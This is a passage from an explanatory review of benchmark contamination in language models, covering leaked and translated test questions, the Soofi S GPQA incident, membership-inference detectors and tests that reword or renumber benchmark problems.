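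Olmo 3 also learned from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries. When the solutions came from a weaker model that solves 84%, Olmo 3 reached only 81–83% instead of 86–87%. Part of the gain probably came from imitating a better solver, and a question leaked on a web forum wouldn't include a solver's work to imitate.

People also learn by practicing on similar problems, and it's hard to say when such practice becomes contamination. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test problem that differs from one of the benchmark's own training problems only in names and numbers. In one, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the other, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both problems ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages, which is 50 in Emil's case and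 47 in Diane's, so recalling one answer doesn't give the other. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is contamination.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection: developers may aim to include every common task in the training data, and if the models then work well in use, it may not matter how shallow their generalization is. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this point, but reply that developers should then say openly that their scores no longer measure performance on unfamiliar problems. They add that even very good performance near the training data may not amount to handling something new.

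Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. A model that has practised on MuSR-style mysteries is better at them, and its score on the unseen half is a fair estimate of how it would do on new mysteries of the same kind. The score is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence of general reasoning.

### Reworded exam questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, reworded test questions turned up in the training data of Soofi S, a newly released open model for German and English from a German research consortium. At its release, The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that it scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture.

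The revised version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrased test questions from GPQA entered the model's training data, in English and in machine-translated German. They were in QA-base, a collection that was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks in both languages. GPQA has no practice questions. The whole test is a single file set, which carries the default label "train" on the hosting site Hugging Face. The consortium's software chose files by their labels, so it took the test questions.

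Outsiders found them soon after the release by reading QA-base, which the consortium had published. The consortium confirmed the finding, checked the rest of the collection, and found three more benchmarks included by the same mistake (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks). It had not used any of the three to evaluate the model.

The consortium withdrew the GPQA-Diamond results in both languages, along with a group of held-out tests that included GPQA. It also released a corrected QA-base and recalculated the averages of all 16 models in its comparison. Soofi S's English average rose from 70.1 to 77.3, presumably because the withdrawn tests were harder than the rest. The English averages in the two versions of the report are therefore not comparable.

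The scores during training did not reveal the leak. GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 in the phase that included QA-base, while HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and maths part of MMLU by 9.0. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions, and finding out would require a second training run without them.

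The consortium announced two safeguards. It now checks every dataset against a list of which parts are meant for training, based on the original publications, and it screens the final training data for n-grams shared with its tests. The list would have prevented this incident. The n-gram screening probably would have missed most of the questions, since they were paraphrased. A few might have matched on a long formula or technical term that paraphrasing left unchanged. The consortium's tests included a German version of GPQA-Diamond, but translations of two differently worded questions rarely share long runs of words. The Decoder describes the new screening as a check against all test questions, which makes it sound more thorough than it is.

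A member of the consortium told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness. That's fair, since people would probably still accept the GPQA scores if the data had been secret. The consortium also cites a test on private questions that confirmed its results, but Ellamind, the company that ran the test, is a member of the consortium.

### Translated questions

The German copies in QA-base raise the question of whether training on a translated test item helps with the original. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it can. The researchers trained two open models on translations of three English benchmarks, one of seven languages at a time, and then tested them in English. On MMLU, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 17.4 points. Spanish helped most, and European languages generally helped more than Asian ones. On MathQA, a set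 of maths problems whose numbers stay the same in translation, Llama 3 8B rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%. On ARC-Challenge the results were mixed, and training on the Korean version lowered Llama's score by 15 points. The researchers attribute this to poor translations.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found smaller effects with Arabic. They trained four small models on English practice material plus none, a tenth, half or all of the translated MMLU test. Every model's English score rose each time the share of translated test material increased, by 2.8 to 11.3 points in total. On XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a given passage, two models improved steadily and the other two did not.

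Some of the MMLU gain may again come from practice. The models that saw more translated test items also saw more multiple-choice questions overall, and the study did not include a model trained on Arabic versions of questions from outside the test. One of the four models began at 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and ended at 28%, so it may mostly have learned to answer in the right format. Practice alone is much less likely to explain the rise from 42% to 95% on MathQA.

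Both studies planted the translations deliberately, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. In the Olmo 3 data, only 1.6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 1.0% of the MBPP duplicates were in another natural language. Translated contamination could become more common as developers translate training data in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a collection of English web text translated into 36 languages, and Soofi S used its German part. The team searched the English documents for test items before translating them, because a text search can miss translated items. But the search used n-grams, so it would still miss items reworded in English.

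Contamination can also spread from an English test to its translations. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that 56% of the dataset and language combinations it surveyed rely on translated content, and that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset. If that dataset is a translation and its English original leaks, evaluators have no other test in the language to compare the score with.

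## Questioning the model when its training data are closed

When a developer keeps its training data private, an outside evaluator has to question the model instead. Anyone with an account can type in part of a test item and read the reply. For downloadable models, and a shrinking number of others, an evaluator can also see the probability the model gives to each token of a text. *Membership inference* means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data.

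### Asking the model to finish a question

The simplest test is to give the model the beginning of a test item and ask it to continue. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers say they trained it on the practice problems of GSM8K and MATH. The researchers gave the model the first 40% of each problem, collected 16 continuations and scored the closest one by ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.55 on GSM8K and 0.62 on MATH.

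When GPT-4o reworded the problems, the averages fell to 0.21 and 0.27. Lan and colleagues conclude that recitation tests fail when the training data and the test are worded differently. The lower figures also give a rough idea of how much of an unfamiliar text a model can complete. For 18% of the reworded GSM8K problems and 19% of the MATH ones, at least one continuation still reached the right answer. A partial match is therefore weak evidence of exposure, especially if the opening of a question largely determines the rest.

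Another test that needs only outputs is to ask the same question many times. A model that works out an answer will usually phrase it differently each time, while a model that recites may keep producing nearly the same text. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, measure how strongly the answers cluster around one version, a method they call CDD. They report a relative improvement of 22% to 30% over other detectors, and that ChatGPT had probably been trained on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Lan and colleagues object that the evidence comes mainly from programming tasks, where strict syntax makes answers similar even without memorization.

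### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recitation test concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks built from real bugs in open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. The reference answer, called the gold patch, is the fix the project's programmers adopted. The reports and fixes are all on the public web.

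OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one task, which involves the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the bug report doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1.

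OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw these details out of each model. It could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained and labelled the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had been given the answer and might reveal it, a second judge checked every "strong" case for leaked hints. OpenAI's staff read the examples that the company published.

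Gemini's example is the most convincing. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of a Django task, and Gemini described the bug (usernames could end in a line break) and wrote out the fix, with the right file, the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.

The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and every model gets that code as part of the benchmark. The quotation shows that Opus had trained on Astropy's code, but not necessarily that it had seen the fix. GPT-5.2 was given a hint containing most of the bug report's title, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch. The model wrote the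 same two new lines but put them three lines too early, where they would stop the function before it looked for a username supplied under another name. A good programmer could have guessed those lines from the hint.

OpenAI concludes that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. That is very likely, but the company doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce from memory, or how often GPT-5's hints could lead a model to a convincing patch that wasn't in its training data. OpenAI could have measured the second figure by running the same procedure on bugs fixed after the models' training cutoffs (the dates after which no material entered their training data). The results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI now recommends, provide partial evidence. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete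 gold patch word for word. If GPT-5's hints had been enough to produce "strong" cases, such cases should have been common on SWE-bench Pro too, unless its fixes are harder to guess.

The audit also doesn't establish how much of the score comes from exposure. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, exposure added at least 6.2 points to its score, but it may have solved some through lucky guesses or ordinary knowledge of Django. OpenAI has a separate reason to distrust high scores, because its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Those flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

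A musicologist who argues from striking similarity also infers access from a close match. GPT-5.2's two lines would not count as strikingly similar, because they are too easy to arrive at independently. Unlike the musicologist, an evaluator can put the same questions to a model that could not have seen the item.

### Looking for words that should have been surprising

Token probabilities can reveal exposure even when a model doesn't recite anything. Training on a text raises the probability of its words, so the obvious statistic is the average log-probability of all its tokens. But most tokens in any text are easy to predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the hardest ones. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and a text from the training data should contain fewer.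 If S is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, their measure is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_i \in S}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

They set k to 20. For a ten-token sentence, the measure uses the two least probable tokens. If the model gives these probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, the result is −5.8. If training on the sentence has raised them to 20% and 5%, the result is −2.3. The evaluator flags texts that score above a chosen cut-off.

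The researchers tested the method on 394 Wikipedia articles about events from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen, and 394 older articles, which they probably had. They report the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Min-K% averaged 72% across five models, compared with 67% for the plain average over all tokens.

Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), much as an unweighted n-gram search flags stock phrases. Later methods measure surprise differently. Min-K%++ adjusts each token's probability using the probabilities of all the other tokens that could have appeared there, which some providers don't disclose. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses the gap between the actual token and the model's first choice. Single texts are still hard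 to classify. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs between 56% and 62% for Min-K% and Min-K%++ on five older open models, depending on the length of the text.

### Seen and unseen, or merely old and new

Even the 72% may overstate how well Min-K% detects training, because the method may have separated old texts from new ones. An article about an event in 2023 contains names and combinations of words that hardly existed earlier, so any older model would assign them low probabilities. The model would assign higher probabilities to the words of an article about an event in 2015, even if the developer had left that article out, because other texts in the training data would have covered the same event.

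An evaluator can check for this by giving the same texts to a program that has no access to the model. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) ran this check on six pairs of seen and unseen collections from different sources. The program could distinguish the two collections in all six pairs using only the text, so a detector that separates them may not be detecting anything about training.

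When the two groups are alike, little signal remains. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, cite research by Duan and others showing that membership inference on single texts is close to chance for real pretraining data. They give two reasons. Models train on most texts only about once, and "unseen" texts share many phrases with texts in the training data, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

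More fundamentally, an outsider can't tell how often such a method raises a false alarm. Measuring that directly would require models identical to the suspect one except that they never trained on the disputed text, and only the developer could make them. Other texts can serve as controls only if they differ from the disputed one in nothing but whether the model trained on them. Without a known false positive rate, a high Min-K% value doesn't prove that a developer used a text. Lau and colleagues accept the same limit for their own method and write that black-box evidence (evidence from outputs alone) cannot prove that specific data were used in training.

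### Whether the published order is more probable

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gets around the objection by testing the arbitrary order of the items in the published file. If the order carries no information, there is no reason to expect a model that never saw the file to give the published order a higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may give it a higher probability because it has learned which question follows which.

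The evaluator joins the items into one long text, reads off its total log-probability, and repeats this for m random orders. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one}}{m+1}.$$

If the published order scores higher than each of 99 shuffled orders, p is 1/100. The shuffled orders provide a control that other methods lack. They contain the same questions, from the same period and in the same style, so the evaluator knows how often chance alone would favour the published order.

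A very small p-value would take an impractical number of shuffles, so the researchers also devised a faster version. It divides the file into r consecutive blocks and computes for each block

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders}).$$

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. The published order now only has to do better than the shuffled orders' average fairly consistently, instead of beating nearly every shuffled order.

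To measure the method's sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and included ten test sets of up to about 1,000 items, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every test set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of contamination in four widely used public models.

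That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test detects only files that entered the training data in their published order. It will miss a question that somebody posted on a forum by itself, and a developer can defeat it by shuffling the items, which leaves the answers in the data. The planted test sets also made up 0.1% of the training text, a much larger share than a small benchmark would have among trillions of tokens. The test can also give false alarms if the published order isn't arbitrary. If a file groups questions by subject, any competent model will assign a higher probability to the original order, even if it never trained on the file.

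### Whether an example helps

Another test uses the fact that models can learn from examples in the prompt. Seeing one question from an unfamiliar benchmark usually makes the next one easier to predict, because it reveals the format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the benchmark already has this information, and the extra question may even interfere with its recall. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) built a method called CoDeC on this idea in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. For each of the N items in a benchmark, they compute

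$$\Delta(x) = \log p(x \text{ after another item}) - \log p(x \text{ alone}),$$

using the average over the tokens of x. The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If a preceding example lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark.

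On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, which are much easier to classify than single texts. The unseen datasets were again newer than the training data, and many were of a different kind.

The scores also rise when a model trains on similar material. After the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, CoDeC gave high scores to the MMLU questions they had left out. They regard this as a strength, since the method still works when the questions are reworded, and they say that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data. But a developer may legitimately train on the practice problems that come with GSM8K, and a method that responds to familiarity with the style can't distinguish this from training on the test.

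### What happens with real benchmarks

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) confirmed this in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. They tested CoDeC and two versions of *dataset inference*. Dataset inference adds up weak signals, such as Min-K%, over many texts and checks whether they are stronger for a suspect set than for a control set. The first version needs a real control set that was not in the model's training data. The second, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses a control set written by another model. Across 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

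One experiment used texts from the Pile, half of which the models had trained on. CoDeC flagged every text collection, seen or unseen, so it was right in 16 of 32 cases. Dataset inference with a real control set was right in 28, so the approach can work when seen and unseen texts are alike. With a synthetic control set and 2,000 texts per collection, it was right in 12. The model that wrote the controls had too little to learn from, and a program could easily tell its writing from the real texts. With nearly all of the data, this version was right in 23 cases.

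Benchmarks are harder to check, because the obvious control for one part of a benchmark is another part, and the two may differ. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, trained it on the practice part of GSM8K but not on MMLU or DROP. For all three sizes of the model, dataset inference correctly flagged GSM8K's practice problems but also wrongly flagged the practice parts of MMLU and DROP. The researchers suspect that those parts differ from the test parts in difficulty or style. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, dataset inference made the opposite error, failing to flag the training questions for any of the medical models.

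A negative result may also mean only that the benchmark is too small. Shihab and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how many items an evaluator needs. Suppose a fraction α of the items were in the training data, and let e be the difference between the average detector scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. To detect the contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluator needs about

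$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

items. An AUC of 62%, the best average for Min-K% in the 2026 comparison, corresponds to e of about 0.43 if both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width. A test on 1,000 items would then usually miss contamination that affects less than 18% of them. Finding 5% would take about 13,300 items, nearly all of MMLU. These figures are rough. When the researchers tried out the sample sizes that the rule prescribed in nine settings, it was inaccurate in all nine, so they recommend simulating the planned test first.

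### Signals that fade after reasoning training

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them to do this first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning can hide contamination introduced during training on the worked solutions.

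They trained a Qwen model on worked solutions that included half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks. Its average score rose to 47.2%, against 38.4% for a model trained only on clean problems. At that point, the average log-probability of the model's own answers separated seen from unseen questions with an AUC of 75%. The AUC fell to 61% after reinforcement learning on clean problems, and several detectors came close to chance after more of this training. But the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, five points more than a clean model that had gone through both stages, so more than half of the inflation remained.

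In a second experiment, the researchers gave four models that could already reason a final round of training on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Average scores rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points, yet most detectors did little better than guessing. CDD had AUCs of 50% to 56%. The models had also become more confident on the half of the questions they hadn't been trained on, which left little difference for a detector to find. Some of the rise may therefore be the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues saw on MuSR, which a detector that looks for memorized items can't measure.

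### Making the model answer without reasoning

Lan and colleagues' Zero-CoT Probe ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) makes the model give its final answer at once, with no written reasoning. A model may still get some problems right because it can do simple sums without writing them down. The researchers therefore also test the model on reworded versions with new numbers, like the seven-tray version of the baker's question, and compare the two scores.

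| Model and problems | In training data? | Right at once, original numbers | Right at once, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K practice problems | Yes | 29.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH practice problems | Yes | 37.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH practice problems | Yes | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | No | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | No | 23.3% | 22.2% |

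GSM1K is a newer imitation of GSM8K that appeared after both models' training cutoffs. The small differences on GSM1K suggest that changing the numbers doesn't make the problems harder, so the larger gaps in the first three rows probably come from exposure. Rewording the problems while keeping the numbers reduced these gaps but didn't close them. The probe also worked on a Qwen model that the researchers had trained on paraphrased test questions and then with reinforcement learning. On 1,000 of those questions, the model immediately answered 26.7% correctly, compared with 16.7% when the numbers were changed.

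With reasoning switched back on, Qwen2.5-Math solved 95.8% of the GSM8K practice problems with their original numbers and 96.2% with new ones. This result matters most for grading. The model had been trained on these problems, and the probe detected traces of the answers, but memorizing them added nothing to its score.

For commercial models, the researchers can only ask for an immediate answer, though GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 complied more than 90% of the time. On MATH-500, a test set of competition problems, GPT-4o got 38.0% right with the original numbers and 32.9% with new ones. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 39.6% and 37.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Lan and colleagues turn the p-value of each gap into a "contamination confidence",

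$$C = \frac{B}{B+1}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\,\ln p},$$

where e is the mathematical constant and C is 0.5 for any p above about 0.37. GPT-4o's result on MATH-500 gives 0.98. The name promises too much. B is the *most* that such a p-value could count in favour of contamination, and the formula assumes even odds beforehand, so C is closer to a ceiling than to a probability. The probe is also limited to problems whose numbers an evaluator can change.

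### Checking examples without probabilities

Lau and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *The Reliability Gap*, adapted CoDeC for models that don't reveal probabilities. They give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, first without any added context and then with passages from similar documents placed before the text. They count only the positions where the added passages change the outcome. For a patent from the training data of one small model, adding the passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, so 85% of the changes were for the worse. For a patent from 2025, it corrected 10 and spoiled 1, so 9% were for the worse.

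Only about one position in ten changes, so the researchers look for likely ones among the words that the text shares with the added passages. Sixteen positions per text are enough, and an audit of 100 texts takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, the method separated seen from unseen collections with an average AUC of 95%, while three earlier methods that also need only outputs reached 56% to 73%. The unseen collections were again newer than the seen ones. The researchers argue that novelty alone wouldn't explain why added passages make predictions worse on seen texts. That is a fair point, but the difference in age is still a problem.

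The method mostly failed on commercial models. It needs a model that continues a text, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead, and the right token appeared at about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts very probably in their training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the recent texts on any of the five models. Lau and colleagues think strong models already predict such material so well that adding passages makes little difference. The method also requires the user to write the start of the model's reply, a feature some providers have withdrawn for their newer models.

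## Changing the questions, or writing new ones, and comparing scores

A model that recites an answer should do worse when the question changes, while a model that works the answer out should do about as well, as long as the new question is no harder. An evaluator can therefore compare a model's scores on a benchmark's original questions with its scores on changed or new ones, as with the six-tray and seven-tray versions of the baker's question. The evaluator doesn't need the training data or token probabilities, so this method works on any model that answers questions.

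The gap between the two scores can have several causes. Let u be the accuracy the model would have had without exposure, and I the score inflation, so that each score is u + I, give or take chance. Then

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (I_{\text{old}} - I_{\text{new}}) + (u_{\text{old}} - u_{\text{new}}) + \text{chance}.$$

The evaluator wants to know $I_{\text{old}}$. The gap between the old and new scores overstates it if the new items are harder, and understates it if exposure to the old items also helps with the new ones, as it did in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues.

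There are four common ways to get new items, and each has its own rival explanation for a fall.

| New items | What else could cause a fall | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem in new words | Unclear wording, or a changed answer | Have people solve the new versions |
| Same structure with new numbers | Harder arithmetic | Compare the numbers, or allow a calculator |
| New problems written to match the old | Harder problems | Test people, and models older than the benchmark |
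| Problems published after the training cutoff | Later problems are harder or need later knowledge | Compare models with different cutoffs |

### The same problem in new words

For their 2026 test on MMLU, Reddy M and Karmakar took 100 questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. The paraphrase uses entirely different words. The indirect version describes the main people or things in the question instead of naming them. The table gives six models' accuracy in percent.

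| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The researchers conclude that models rely partly on familiar wording. The results for Llama and Qwen3 support this, since both models' scores fell by about 14 points on each new version. If a model's scores on the two versions are independent, chance alone can shift the difference between them by about 12 or 13 points either way on 100 questions, so the other models' changes could all be noise. A more sensitive check counts only the questions where the result changed. If 20 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven only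 about 1% of the time.

The experiment has other problems. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its own score rose 8.9 points on them. The grading program probably failed to read DeepSeek-R1's answers. That model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and in a separate test it never filled in a missing word exactly, while the other models did so at least half the time. The average score on the original questions is 61.5% in the results by model but 66.0% in the results by subject, which should cover the same answers, so the fall on the indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

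Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and Reddy M and Karmakar link these drops to the results of their web search for leaked questions. But the high leak rates they cite come from other subjects, such as accounting and philosophy. Science and maths had the highest leak rate in that search, yet maths scores fell by only 5.1 points. Legal questions often depend on exact details, and a rewording that omits one can make the reference answer wrong. The indirect versions also require the model to work out who or what the question describes before answering.

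Even a good paraphrase test can miss contamination, because what a model learns from one wording can carry over to another. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on reworded questions did very well on the originals.

### The same structure with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates that keep the solution steps but replace names and numbers with variables, under conditions such as that the answer must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 new test sets, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the scores on the new sets. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The team suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesized that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning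 logically.

Part of the variation is due to chance, since each score is based on only 100 questions. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* calculated confidence intervals for the original scores. The 95% interval for Llama 3 8B's score of 74% is about 65% to 82%, which includes all its scores on the 50 new sets (about 69% to 81%).

The new problems also had larger numbers. In the original version of the team's example problem, a child has 62 toys and the answer is 14. The template for new versions draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original problem. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the new ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. But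 the estimated difference for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points, and one template can't represent all 100.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed the shift towards larger numbers across the benchmark and retested 20 of the models. They measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding up their base-10 logarithms, a sum they call γ. The baker's question has 6, 14 and 29, which gives 3.39. Seven trays instead of six raise it only to 3.45, while 60, 140 and 290 would give 6.39. They then fitted the model

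$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = b_0 + b_1 V + b_2 \gamma + d_t,$$

where V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $d_t$ allows each template t to have its own difficulty. The coefficient $b_1$ is the effect of changing the problem after allowing for larger numbers.

Scores changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models when the analysis left out the term for number size. Adding the term made the change insignificant for four of those eight. When the models wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

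These results weaken the original claim but don't show that the other models had no inflated scores. A test with only 100 original problems is too small to detect many score drops of a few points. The agreement among 21 of 25 models is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all answered the same original problems. If those problems had easier numbers, that would have helped every model.

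The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from a different change, adding a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus wrote new ones for 945 problems. The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study, but many of the new clauses could reasonably affect the answer. In a problem about points, for example, Opus added that officials had later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers.

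GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. On those, scores fell by at most 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so the recovery is due to better questions and not just better models. A language model used as a filter may discard the clauses that mislead language models, but scores also showed no clear fall with a second filter that kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%.

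### New problems written to match GSM8K

A template can produce only problems with the same solution steps as an old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write an entirely new test, GSM1K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from language models. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

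Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for maths, solved 82.6% of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems but only 75.4% of GSM1K. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$0.072 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.826 \times 0.174}{1319} + \frac{0.754 \times 0.246}{1205}} = 0.072 \pm 0.032,$$

or 4.0 to 10.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o scored 93.1% and 92.9%. The same calculation gives an interval from −1.8 to 2.2 points, which fits no inflation at all but also fits 2 points of it.

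Of the 63 models, 17 showed a significant drop in score, when only one or two would be expected to by chance. The largest drop was 8.0 points, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size.

The team checked in several ways whether GSM1K was harder than GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1K problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1K problems. With so few people, this check could miss a difference of a tenth in either direction. The team also tried models older than GSM8K, but the largest GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either test, so it could hardly reveal a difference in difficulty. The best evidence is that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both scored slightly higher on GSM1K, which would be odd if its problems were much harder.

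The prompt can also produce or hide a gap. DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1K with one prompt format, and 76.0% and 69.6% with another. The first format made the model look uncontaminated mainly because it kept the model from giving answers the grading program could read. An evaluator should try more than one format and distrust a gap when either score is unusually low.

Zhang and colleagues found that models with larger gaps tended to give the GSM8K problems higher probabilities, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the problems. But Math-Shepherd had a large gap and gave the problems fairly low probabilities. Its developers may have trained it on material similar to GSM8K or chosen the version that scored best on it, and either could raise its score even if the test items weren't in its training data. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though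 a few GSM8K items were in their training data.

A model can also show a gap and still solve many new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6.3 points, but it still solved half of GSM1K. The strongest models may have no gap because they can solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. The team finds this more likely than unusually careful filtering of the training data, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap.

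### Problems published after the training cutoff

When problems have known publication dates, evaluators check whether a model's accuracy falls on those published after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, showed such a fall for several models.

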